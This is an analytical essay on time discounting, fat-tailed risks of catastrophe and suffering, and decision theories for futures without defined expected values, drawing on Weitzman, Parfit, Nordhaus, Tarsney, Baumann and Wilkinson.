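People disagree about the right discount rate, and averaging the proposed rates gives a misleading answer. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, shows that one should average the weights that the rates produce. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, the average rate is 3 per cent, which gives a harm 1,000 years away a weight of about 10^(−13). But the weight is about 4.5 × 10^(−5) at 1 per cent and practically zero at 5 per cent, so the average weight is about 2.3 × 10^(−5), more than 200 million times the weight at the average rate.

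The effective rate falls over time as the higher rates come to count for less. It averages 1.7 per cent over the first 100 years and 1.07 per cent over the first 1,000. In the limit it reaches the lowest rate with any probability, which Weitzman allows to be zero. A falling rate also removes an oddity of constant discounting. At a constant 4 per cent, a catastrophe in 400 years counts for about a fifty-fifth as much as the same catastrophe in 300 years, though hardly anyone feels such a difference between two dates so far away.

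The algebra is the same as for hazard rates. If d is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and k, the average weight of a harm t years away is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt), which for large t falls only in proportion to 1/t. Tarsney mentions a more general version, which covers many continuous distributions that reach down to zero. Because the weight falls so slowly, a constant stream of suffering with no hazard has an infinite discounted total.

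The expected total can remain finite when both rates are uncertain. If h and d are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent, a constant stream of suffering has an expected discounted duration of about 139 years, because both rates are rarely close to zero at once. But the expected total is infinite again if the number of victims grows by even a fixed amount each year, or if someone assigns a 10 per cent probability to a discount rate of exactly zero.

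Weitzman's 1998 argument assumes that uncertainty about the future return on capital persists. If returns keep drifting back to a known average, the lowest possible rate does not determine how much to discount the most distant future. The argument also concerns a factual question, since the return on capital depends on things like technological progress, whereas pure time preference is largely an ethical matter. Averaging over possible rates of pure time preference means treating doubt about ethics like doubt about the economy, and Tarsney notes that philosophers disagree about whether this is right. Weitzman does average over these rates in the 2011 paper, and finds that a small chance of a rate near zero can make the expected harm from climate change infinite if the probability distribution for temperature has a heavy enough tail.

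### The case against pure time preference

Wilkinson lists Henry Sidgwick, Ramsey and Derek Parfit among the philosophers who defended impartiality about time. Sidgwick held that, from a universal point of view, when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey, working out in 1928 how much a nation should save, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

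In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it injures a child a hundred years later. The injury is no less bad than if it had happened the next day. He points out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit thinks that people who defend discounting usually have something else in mind, such as the difficulty of predicting remote effects or the greater wealth of later generations. These considerations correlate only roughly with how far in the future an effect occurs, so he argues for taking each into account directly. If a prediction is uncertain, one should assign it a lower probability without treating the predicted event as less important.

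One reply is that special ties might permit people today to favour their children's generation over remote descendants, just as they permit parents to favour their own children over strangers. Parfit accepts some such partiality but denies that it excuses inflicting grave harm. Special ties also don't support a constant discount rate, since nobody has closer ties to people 2,000 years away than to people 3,000 years away.

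Economists such as Kenneth Arrow have objected that impartiality demands too much. Investments can benefit every later generation, so a generation that gave them all equal weight would have to live very frugally. In a simple model with a constant return on capital, it should save a fraction 1/η of its income, which is half if η is 2. This is a serious objection to an unlimited duty to help the future, but Parfit replies that we can limit the required sacrifice directly, without a discount rate. Discounting also makes it acceptable to cause a distant catastrophe for a small present gain.

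A more technical defence of discounting is that giving all times equal weight can make it impossible to compare options. If the future contains infinite amounts of good and bad, adding or removing a finite amount does not change the total. As Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) explain in *Longtermism in an infinite world*, exponential discounting is one way to avoid this problem, but it gives much less support to longtermism. They prefer to extend the theory of value so that people can ignore whatever they cannot affect. If people can affect only a finite part of the universe, they can then compare options by what happens in that part. This seems better than discounting just to make the sums finite, which is open to the same objection as choosing a prior for that purpose.

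Economists do not agree on a rate for time discounting. Weitzman thinks it is somewhere between zero and about 1 per cent a year, and reports that a notable minority of very distinguished economists favour a rate close to zero.

### Agony late in one very long life

A single victim who suffers for a million years is a hard case for both sides. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the million years count as 1,000 years of agony now, and the first 1,000 years account for 632 of those. Everything after year 10,000 counts as about 17 days. Someone who discounted at this rate would therefore rather spare the victim 18 days of agony now than the last 990,000 years, even though the pain would feel the same in year 10,001 as it does today.

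The appeal to special ties does little to justify discounting here, since the same person suffers at the beginning and at the end. A defender might reply that after 10,000 years the victim would have lost every memory and plan that connects them to their earlier life. Parfit held that such connections are what matters in survival, and that it can be reasonable to care less about one's own future as they fade. But he also thought that morality then protects one's future self as it protects other people. If the victim in year 10,001 is in effect a stranger, their agony counts as much as any stranger's.

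The argument about excessive sacrifice does apply to this victim. It may limit what others have to give up for them, but that limit would be the same whether the agony happened in year 1 or year 10,001.

The technical defence of discounting is stronger if the agony never ends. Without discounting, endless agony for one person and endless agony for a million people both have an infinite total, so adding up the agony cannot show that the second is worse. With a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the second is a million times worse. But endless agony for one person then counts as only 1,000 years, which is less than one year of the same agony now for 1,001 people. This is a serious drawback, particularly since we can tell without discounting that endless agony for a million people is worse, because it includes everything bad in the one-person case and more.

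### The chance that later events wipe out an effect

A project that changes the world today may make no difference in a million years, because later events would have led to the same result anyway. Its expected effect therefore shrinks over time, as it would under time discounting. Someone who rejects pure time preference should still allow for this, because it reflects how likely the effect is to last.

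Tarsney models this chance in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. The model compares two ways to spend $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries and gains 10,000 years of healthy life, which serves as the unit of value. The other goes to research that makes human extinction less likely, for instance by preventing pandemics. The research project makes a lasting difference only until the first "exogenous nullifying event". That may be a later catastrophe that would destroy civilisation even if the project had succeeded, or the rise of another civilisation that would fill the gap if it had failed. If such events occur at a rate r, the project's expected value is

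p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

where time starts 1,000 years from now. The symbols have these meanings and values:

- p is the increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years. Tarsney assumes that all human labour over that period could raise the chance by at least 1 per cent. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of the labour, p is 2 × 10^(−14).
- v_e is the value of life on Earth, set at 6 billion healthy years per year.
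- v_s is the value of life around each settled star, set at 300 million healthy years per year.
- n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t, if people spread at a tenth of the speed of light. It grows with the cube of time, quickly within the Milky Way and more slowly beyond it.

Tarsney chose most of these values to be unfavourable to longtermism. Other published estimates imply a p as high as 10^(−7), which would multiply the results by five million. The table gives the research project's value relative to the health programmes. The last column shows the results if people never leave the solar system and civilisation there can last at most 500 million years.

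| Rate of nullifying events per year | Value if people settle the stars | Value if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The research project is better than the health programmes if r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year with space settlement, or below about 1 in 83 million without it. With settlement, over part of the range, making r ten times smaller makes the project ten thousand times more valuable, because the effect lasts ten times as long and reaches a region a thousand times larger. r is the hardest number to estimate, partly because it depends on how often intelligent life arises elsewhere, and published estimates of that differ by more than 200 powers of ten. The project can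 be better even if the effect doesn't last for billions of years. If r is 1 in 100,000 per year and space is settled, the project is worth 33,000 times as much as the health programmes, and 99 per cent of that value arrives within about a million years.

Tarsney asks how much confidence in favourable values of r would be enough, rather than choosing a single value. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is then at most one in a million, the research project is worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. Adding a small chance of faster travel and, given settlement, a one in a million chance of computers around each star that run 10^25 happy lives raises the figure to 1.6 × 10^11. An anonymous reviewer said they might put the chance of such computers or of near-light travel as low as 10^(−1000), in which case these scenarios would add practically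 nothing. Tarsney considers that overconfident but admits that the evidence does not settle the matter.

The same reasoning applies to projects that aim to prevent suffering, where it is easy to confuse how long a bad outcome would last with how long preventing it makes a difference. Suppose a cruel regime, once established, would collapse at a rate of 1 in 1 million per year, and so would last a million years on average. Suppose also that if people prevent it now, a similar regime arises later at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year. The effect of preventing it fades at the sum of the two rates, so success now spares the world only about 999 years of the regime on average. To claim the full million years, the project's supporters would have to show that a world that escapes the regime once is likely to stay free of it.

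## Estimating the tail from past disasters and limited data

The tail exponents in the earlier sections were assumptions, chosen to show what would follow from them. Economists and statisticians have tried to estimate from data how fast probability falls as disasters get worse. Most of their work concerns climate damage and war, which are far smaller than an astronomical outcome. One well-known argument from this work is that a shortage of data can by itself make an expected loss infinite.

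### Weitzman's dismal theorem

That argument comes from Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In the model, people consume 1 unit now and C units about two centuries later, after climate damage. Weitzman asks how much they should give up now to secure one extra unit later. Apart from a discount for time, the answer is the average of C^(−η), where η is the measure of diminishing value from Ramsey's formula. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption.

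Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve. If people know the curve's spread, the average is finite. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, so they average over every spread that could have produced the data. This gives a Student t distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Under a bell curve, the chance of a result at least ten times the spread below the average is about 8 × 10^(−24). Under a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom (the number of observations plus an allowance for prior knowledge), it is about 8 × 10^(−7).

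The tail is even more serious than those figures suggest, because it concerns the logarithm of consumption. If C drops from 10^(−10) to 10^(−20), its logarithm doubles, so with ten degrees of freedom the probability falls by a factor of about 2^10, or roughly 1,000, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of 10^20. With more data, the same problem appears at lower levels of consumption. With a thousand degrees of freedom, doubling the logarithm cuts the probability by a factor of about 10^301, but a drop from 10^(−200) to 10^(−400) raises the value of an extra unit by a factor of 10^400. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite for any finite amount of data. Weitzman calls a general version of this result the dismal theorem.

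The theorem covers many starting curves, including some that would give a finite answer if people knew the spread. Its two main assumptions are that the prior for the spread falls no faster than some power of the spread, so that very large spreads keep a little probability, and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero. A prior that falls more steeply can make the answer finite, but Weitzman points out that the answer then depends heavily on the choice of prior.

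To show that the tail could matter in practice, Weitzman pooled 22 studies of how far the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Allowing for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils and wetlands, he estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman calls these estimates "wildly uncertain" and thinks the uncertainty makes them harder to ignore.

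### A cap on the value of avoiding catastrophe

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a lowest possible level of consumption, D, at which people die. D depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of death. If they value a life at 100 times a person's yearly consumption and η = 2, D is about 0.01. Weitzman thinks the survival of civilisation may be worth far more than that. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, D is about 0.001, and the greatest possible value of an extra unit of consumption rises from about 10,000 to about a million. For any fixed amount of data, the expected loss grows without limit as this maximum rises.

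In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects to leaving out a cap. Suppose deflecting an asteroid costs $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even when the chance of an impact is 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. If a world that consumes $100 trillion a year values its survival at 100 times that amount, it should pay when the chance of an impact is above about 1 in 1,000. At 1,000 times, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000.

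Both economists can accept these figures, but they disagree about how much a cap settles. Weitzman is right that the answer still depends on a number nobody knows. Still, a disagreement over whether to pay at odds of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 is much easier to handle than an infinite loss.

Nordhaus also questions the climate figures. Weitzman averaged the studies' upper limits, which gives a poor study as much influence as a good one. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the average of their upper limits can be more than 15 times the limit from the combined data. Nordhaus also uses 400,000 years of ice-core records to argue that warming cannot exceed about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already replied to this kind of argument by saying that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage, because nobody knows what the highest possible temperatures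 would do.

Economic history provides a more direct test. Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1 per cent. Nordhaus measured the severity of a decline as 1/C and estimated a tail exponent of about 4.2. The average of C^(−η) is finite if this exponent is greater than η, so 4.2 is comfortably high enough when η = 2.

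The margin is smaller for the worst declines. The estimated exponent is 2.36 (standard error 0.75) for falls of more than 70 per cent and 2.31 (standard error 0.43) for the 30 largest declines in a related sample, so both estimates are within one standard error of 2, where the average becomes infinite. The real uncertainty is larger because the periods overlap, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Nordhaus's conclusion that the tail is not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply is therefore reasonable for ordinary disasters but weakly supported for the largest ones.

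Even an infinite expected loss need not determine policy. Nordhaus gives the example of a rule against building within 100 metres of an earthquake fault, based on the worst earthquake in a century. If planning for rarer earthquakes hardly changes the distance, the tail doesn't matter much. If the best distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, as planners consider rarer earthquakes, there is no best rule. But if nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, their size would make no difference to asteroid policy.

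*High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) tested fat-tailed distributions in a standard climate-economy model. The estimated harm depended strongly on the tail, but under some plausible assumptions the choice of time discount also mattered. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to their technical form.

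### Baumann's measure of inequality between futures

The dismal theorem matters for suffering because the lognormal model in Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* is certain to have a finite mean only when the spread is known. The mean is the median times e^(σ^2/2), where σ is the spread of the natural logarithm of the amount of suffering. It is 7.4 times the median when σ = 2, 90 times when σ = 3, and about 5 × 10^21 times when σ = 10.

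Nobody knows σ for future suffering. If someone is almost sure that it is 2 but gives a one in a million chance that it is 10, the unlikely case adds about 5 × 10^15 times the median to the mean. The mean is finite only if the probability of a large σ falls about as fast as a bell curve. Estimating σ from limited observations, with a prior like Weitzman's, would make expected suffering infinite unless the amount of suffering has a ceiling.

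Baumann compares distributions of future suffering by their Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every possible future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if nearly all the expected suffering comes from a tiny fraction of futures. Baumann suggests 0.75 as a possible threshold for saying that the worst outcomes dominate. For comparison, the Gini coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

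| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.50 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 |
| Pareto, tail exponent a above 1 | 1/(2a − 1) |

Take a Pareto distribution with a = 1.25 and a smallest severity of 1 million person-years. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The mean is a/(a − 1) times the smallest severity, which is 5 million person-years. The median is only about 1.7 million.
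2. The chance of exceeding s million person-years is s^(−1.25). It reaches 1 per cent at about 40 million, so the worst 1 per cent of outcomes begin there.
3. The mean of the outcomes above any level is five times that level, so the worst 1 per cent average about 200 million person-years. They contribute 1 per cent of that, or 2 million, to the overall mean of 5 million. Their share is 40 per cent.
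4. By Newman's formula, the worst fraction p of outcomes has a share of p^0.2. The average of p^0.2 over all fractions from 0 to 1 is 1/1.2, or 0.833. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.67, as the formula does.

This distribution is about as unequal as global income and falls short of Baumann's threshold of 0.75, which would require an exponent of 1.17 or less.

Baumann looks at several real-world cases to judge how common such distributions are. Deaths in wars and natural disasters have heavy tails, so concentrating on the worst ones is at least plausible. People don't take this to extremes, though, and few worry about an earthquake that could kill half the population. Police forces likewise spend much, but not all, of their budgets on the worst crimes. These habits are weaker evidence than death tolls because they show what people pay attention to, which may differ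 from where most of the harm is. Baumann also doubts that a single source dominates present-day suffering. Factory farming is a candidate, but industrial fishing and insect farming might rival it.

Suffering may vary more between futures than deaths do between wars, because most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with what physics allows. Baumann replies that war deaths also span many powers of ten, and is not convinced that expected suffering varies by more than six powers of ten (a factor of a million) between future states of the world. Baumann recommends spending a significant fraction of resources on the worst cases and the rest on other outcomes.

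### The exponent for wars

Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 (*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, 2019). A power law is a good fit for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti used several databases that also include civil wars (*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, 2016). Cirillo and Taleb went back two thousand years and also counted civilian deaths (*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, 2015). *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compared whole wars with the individual events within them.

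| Source | What it counts as one event | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset | A war between states, 1823–2003 | 0.53 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | A war, conflict or battle, 1816–2014 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | A conflict, AD 1–2015 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* | A whole war | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* | One event within a war | about 1.5 |

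Like Newman, most of these papers give the density exponent, which is 1 larger than the exponent in Baumann's formula. Someone who put Clauset's published figure of 1.53 into the formula would get a Gini coefficient of 0.49 and wrongly conclude that war sizes are no more unequal than exponentially distributed values. The correct exponent is 0.53, for which the formula does not apply because the mean is infinite. With that exponent, a war at least ten times as large is only about 3.4 times less likely. Natural disasters look similar, with exponents between 0.48 and 0.81 in Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's data.

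In the last row of the table, the mean is finite for attacks and battles within a war but not for whole wars, so the answer depends on what counts as one event. The evidence for an exact power law is also limited, because 51 wars are too few to rule out other heavy-tailed distributions. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits power laws to events in two recent conflicts but does not check how well they fit.

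No war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb fit a distribution that ends at the world population, 7.2 billion. When past deaths are scaled up to that population, conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths average about 18 million in the record, but about 37 million in the fitted distribution. The recorded average is too low because the record contains no war close to the limit. Taleb and Douady, in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, find a similar bias in measures like Baumann's. When tails are fat, a sample tends to understate the share of the total that comes from the top 1 per cent.

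Even for war, most of the expected harm can come from events larger than any that have happened. If Clauset's exponent applied up to a sharp limit of eight billion deaths, about 95 per cent of expected battle deaths would come from wars larger than the Second World War, and about two-thirds would come from wars that kill more than 800 million people.

### How far the war record reaches

According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset has estimated how long the world might wait for a war with a billion battle deaths, if the relative peace since 1945 reflects no real change in what causes large wars. With a power-law exponent of 0.53 and 51 large wars in 181 years, such a war would occur roughly once every 1,900 years on average. The same calculation gives a war with ten billion battle deaths, more than the number of people alive, every 6,500 years. The probability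 must therefore start to fall faster than the power law at some size above the largest war on record, but we can't determine that size from the record.

Civil wars show such a bend. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how yearly battle deaths changed within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. In both civil wars and wars between states, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold in a year as to fall tenfold. But very large civil wars tended to become less intense, while wars between states showed no such tendency. Someone who had seen only small civil wars could not have predicted this from the shape of the curve.

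Changes in the risk also take a long time to detect. Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly for soldiers as the Second World War. Large wars have been rarer since 1945, but that pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it was unlikely to be due to chance.

Cirillo and Taleb put the deaths in the Second World War, including civilians, at about 73 million. If each death came with a year of extreme suffering, the total would be almost 10^8 person-years. An astronomical outcome of 10^20 person-years would be about a trillion times worse than that. The largest war behind Clauset's estimate was only about 2,400 times the size of the smallest. If the curve did continue as far as 10^20 person-years, the astronomical outcome would be about 2 million times less likely than the smaller one with an exponent of 0.53, and about 100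 million times less likely with 0.67. In both cases it would add far more to expected harm than wars do.

But there is little reason to think the curve continues that far. Wars kill people who already exist, and they end when one side wins or both run out of means to fight. To cause 10^20 person-years of suffering, something would have to create vast numbers of new victims or keep eight billion people in agony for about 12.5 billion years. The record of past wars is good evidence about conflicts with up to tens of millions of deaths, weak evidence about conflicts that could kill most of humanity, and hardly any evidence about anything worse. It does count against using a bell curve for the harms people cause, which is the curve Karnofsky's adjustment uses for the value of actions.

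The absence of a catastrophe from history is not very informative either. If something has not happened in 5,000 years and its yearly probability has been constant, the usual 95 per cent confidence standard rules out only probabilities above about 1 in 1,700 a year, or 6 per cent a century. Such a record cannot support an estimate as low as 10^(−20). If new technology makes the event possible, even the 6 per cent limit does not apply.

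### Many causes in one tail

Even if future suffering has a fat tail, it may come from many sources, as the word counts from the Center for Reducing Suffering illustrate. The Center also reports that the top 20 per cent of earners in the United States receive about half of all income, and that in 2007 the richest 1 per cent owned 35 per cent of the country's wealth. But that 1 per cent was more than three million people, who had made their money in many different industries.

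On this view, a fat tail is mainly a reason to ignore the smallest outcomes. The poorest 60 per cent of Americans owned less than 5 per cent of the wealth, so a tax collector who wanted to raise money efficiently could ignore them. Similarly, someone trying to reduce suffering could ignore the many scenarios that contain very little of it, but would still have a wide range of scenarios to choose from.

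When the tail contains many scenarios, broad work can reduce expected suffering more than narrow work. Suppose the worst 1 per cent of outcomes account for half of expected suffering and consist of 100 equally important scenarios. A project that makes one of these scenarios 10 per cent less likely reduces expected suffering by 0.05 per cent, while a project that makes every harmful outcome 0.1 per cent less likely reduces it by 0.1 per cent.

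Uncertainty about which scenarios are the worst strengthens this argument. The Center compares choosing a scenario to drawing the longest of a hundred tickets. People who choose by speculation will probably pick the wrong ticket, and the worst source of suffering may be one that nobody has thought of. The Center therefore favours building a movement and studying priorities more widely, since both could help against many sources at once. This is a good reason not to commit everything to one scenario, but it doesn't show that broad work is better in general. A vague project may have no measurable effect on any scenario, and a narrow project can still be better if it targets a cause that is both unusually large and unusually easy to prevent.

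### A second tail of prevented suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* argues that human civilisation might prevent suffering on a huge scale, mainly by settling regions of space that a crueller alien civilisation would otherwise control. The distribution of possible effects of human survival would then have a tail on each side, but the discussion so far has covered only the suffering that humanity might cause.

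In the post's simple model, if N civilisations together cause an amount S of suffering, and we know nothing special about our own, we should expect it to cause S/N. But this average does not determine the tails. Ten civilisations might cause ten units of suffering in total because each causes one, or because one causes 60, another prevents 50 and the rest have no effect. The post compares this with people's effects on animals. An average person adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but some people prevent a great deal of it through campaigning.

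The size of the second tail depends on whether humanity will meet other civilisations. The post quotes an estimate by Lukas Finnveden that relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. On this estimate, other civilisations would, on average, already have settled 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time humans arrived. They would eventually take about 70 per cent of the remainder if humans did not. Human expansion would therefore replace another civilisation in about 3.5 per cent of the reachable universe and fill otherwise empty space in only about 1.5 per cent.

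If so, preventing human extinction could increase or reduce total suffering, depending on how humans compare with the civilisations they would replace. The Center thinks humanity would probably cause more suffering than it prevents, in expectation, and recommends improving human values and cooperation because this would help in both tails. The recommendation is sensible even for someone who doubts that aliens exist, since it also makes suffering caused by humans less likely. Wars provide 51 data points for the upper part of a curve, but nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so any exponent for the suffering that humanity might prevent comes entirely from assumptions.

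## Whether the long-term future has an expected value at all

If the future could hold either vast happiness or vast suffering, and the probability of each falls too slowly as its size grows, the future has no expected value. Some hypothetical coin games have the same problem. Wilkinson argues that the real future has it too, and that it affects every choice people make now.

The argument applies to people who accept three claims. Impartiality means that a life is worth the same wherever and whenever someone lives it. Additivity means that one outcome is better than another if the total value of its lives is greater. Expected value theory ranks options by their expected totals. Many longtermists reason this way, and Wilkinson's 2022 draft presented the argument as a problem for longtermism. But the claims are only about which options are better, so people who think rights or promises limit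 what we may do can accept them too.

Wilkinson assumes that every possible future has a finite total value. The trouble comes from how slowly the probabilities fall as the totals grow.

### A future of isolated civilisations

Someone might one day play the Pasadena game with lives as the stakes, and even a tiny chance of this leaves the whole future without an expected value. Wilkinson does not rely on this quick argument, because perhaps we know that nobody will ever play such a game. It may also be less rash to rule out one particular way of spreading probability over all sizes of future than to rule out a future of any particular size.

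The main argument starts at a time t, perhaps a thousand or a billion years from now, after which our evidence supports no specific predictions except that existing trends continue. Wilkinson thinks it would be wildly overconfident to give humanity no chance of surviving until then. He models what could follow with these assumptions:

- Life spreads into many clusters, for instance in different galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant clusters eventually move apart so fast that nothing that happens in one can affect another, even at the speed of light.
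- Each cluster has a fixed chance per year of dying out and a fixed chance of founding a new cluster, which is at least as large.
- Every cluster adds the same amount of value per year, so the total is proportional to the number of cluster-years ever lived.
- The average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad.

Isolation matters because a single disaster can end a civilisation on one planet, while a thousand isolated civilisations would need a thousand separate disasters. Statisticians call this kind of model a birth-and-death process. Wilkinson replaces its complicated distribution with a simpler one, the Aquila game, in which a total value of v has the probability density

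c/(b + |v|^(3/2))

where b and c are positive constants. The tail exponent is ½ on both sides, so a total a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely. The good outcomes and the bad outcomes both have infinite sums, which leaves the expected value undefined.

However, the birth-and-death process has this tail only if clusters die out exactly as often as they found new ones. Suppose life after t starts with one cluster, and the total is measured in average cluster lifetimes. When the rates are equal, the total has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of exceeding a million lifetimes, and its mean is infinite. If new clusters appear 1 per cent less often than old ones die, the mean is only 100 lifetimes. If they appear 1 per cent more often, there is about a 1 per cent chance that life never dies out and the total is infinite, a possibility Wilkinson has excluded. If life does die out, the mean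 is again 100 lifetimes.

Wilkinson's conclusion can still hold despite this problem, because nobody knows the rates. Suppose clusters die out more often than they establish new ones, by a margin that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent. For any given margin, the mean total is one lifetime divided by the margin. Averaging over the margins gives an infinite result, as it did for an unknown hazard rate. The tail exponent is now 1 instead of ½, but the expected value is still undefined.

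Wilkinson considers two other objections. The first is that some exotic physical event might destroy every cluster at once, but there is also some chance that no such event is possible, and that chance is enough to keep the tails heavy. The second is that good futures may be more likely than bad ones, since people generally try to make their descendants happy. Wilkinson models this with a Skewed Aquila game, which has a larger constant on one side than on the other, and its expected value is also undefined.

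### Averages that never settle

The Cauchy distribution, which is the distribution of the Agnesi game mentioned earlier, also has a tail exponent of 1 on both sides. One can picture it with a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall. Someone repeatedly turns the lamp to a random direction facing the wall and measures how far the spot of light falls from the point on the wall nearest the lamp, counting distances to the left as negative.

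Half the spots land within a metre of the nearest point, but when the beam is almost parallel to the wall, the spot may be kilometres away. In 100 turns there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one spot lands more than 100 metres away, which would shift the average by over a metre. In 10,000 turns there is the same chance of a spot more than 10,000 metres away, which would again shift the average by over a metre. Because the extremes grow in proportion to the number of turns, the average never settles, and the average of a million turns is exactly as unpredictable as a single turn.

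Ignoring the most distant spots does not give a definite answer either. If someone counts only the spots up to n metres away on each side, the mean is zero. If they count up to 2n metres on the right and n on the left, the mean is about 22 centimetres, however large n is. Cook points out in *The truncated Cauchy paradox* that a suitable choice of endpoints can produce any value.

The Aquila game is even less stable. Because its tail exponent is ½, the average of 100 games is about 100 times as spread out as a single game. The argument that people who maximise expected value do better in the long run doesn't apply here, because the average result doesn't settle towards any value as more games are played.

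### Five choices

Wilkinson tests decision theories on five simplified choices. In each of them, an Aquila game, possibly skewed, represents the far future.

1. Someone chooses between two breakfast cereals, with no evidence that either affects the future.
2. Someone can save a child's life now, which adds the same amount to the value of every possible future.
3. Someone can campaign for better political institutions, which makes a good far future more likely and a bad one less likely.
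4. Someone can reduce the risk of extinction, which makes it more likely that there is a far future at all.
5. Someone can start a project that has several of these effects, as most real projects would.

Expected value theory cannot rank any of these pairs. Under the theory, the two cereals aren't even equally good, because neither option has an expected value to compare, and saving the child isn't an improvement. Wilkinson considers this absurd and concludes that the theory must be extended or replaced.

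Some of these choices do not require expected values. Tarsney explores a rule called stochastic dominance, under which one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. The rule supports saving the child and campaigning. But it does not settle whether to reduce extinction risk, because survival makes both very good and very bad futures more likely.

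### Ways to extend expected value theory

One extension uses the weak expectation, the value that the average of many plays would approach. Easwaran introduced it in *Strong and weak expectations*, knowing that some games have none. The Aquila game has none, so the theory ranks none of Wilkinson's five pairs. Alexander (2011) argues in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that even when a weak expectation exists, it can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

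Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two options by their differences in each state of the world. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* shows how easily this can fail. The Altadena game always pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game if both depend on the same coin. But if each has its own coin, the positive and negative differences both have infinite sums, so the theory can't compare the games.

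Meacham instead lines up the outcomes of each option from worst to best, then compares the worst 1 per cent of one with the worst 1 per cent of the other, and so on up to the best. The Altadena game is then a dollar better whichever coins are used. Wilkinson tests this version too. Saving the child is better by exactly the value of the child's life, and the campaign is better because it improves the outcome at every rank. But reducing extinction risk makes the best outcomes better and the worst outcomes worse, by infinite amounts in both cases, so the theory doesn't determine whether it is better overall. Combining weak and relative expectations, as *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers 2014) does, would not help, because the average difference does not settle on a value either.

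Lining up outcomes by rank can also rule out a double-or-nothing bet, even though such a bet seems fair for any particular prize. Suppose a St. Petersburg game pays 1, 2, 4 and so on, and someone offers to toss another fair coin to double the prize or cancel it. Taking the offer leaves the chances of winning 2, 4, 8 and so on unchanged, but replaces a one-half chance of winning 1 with a one-half chance of winning nothing. Meacham's theory therefore forbids taking it. Meacham accepts this result and concludes that some principles that work for finite gambles fail for infinite ones.

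Easwaran later proposed principal values. A game's principal value is the limit, as n grows, of its expected value counting only outcomes with values between −n and n. The principal value of the ordinary Aquila game is zero, and saving a child raises it by the value of the child's life. But a game skewed towards good outcomes has an infinite principal value with or without the saved life, so the theory can't rank the two. *The mean* (2012), a mathematical survey, likewise notes that such generalised averages are really only useful when the two tails are of similar size. Meacham combines principal values with the comparison by rank, so that the theory also determines whether playing the Pasadena game is better than not playing.

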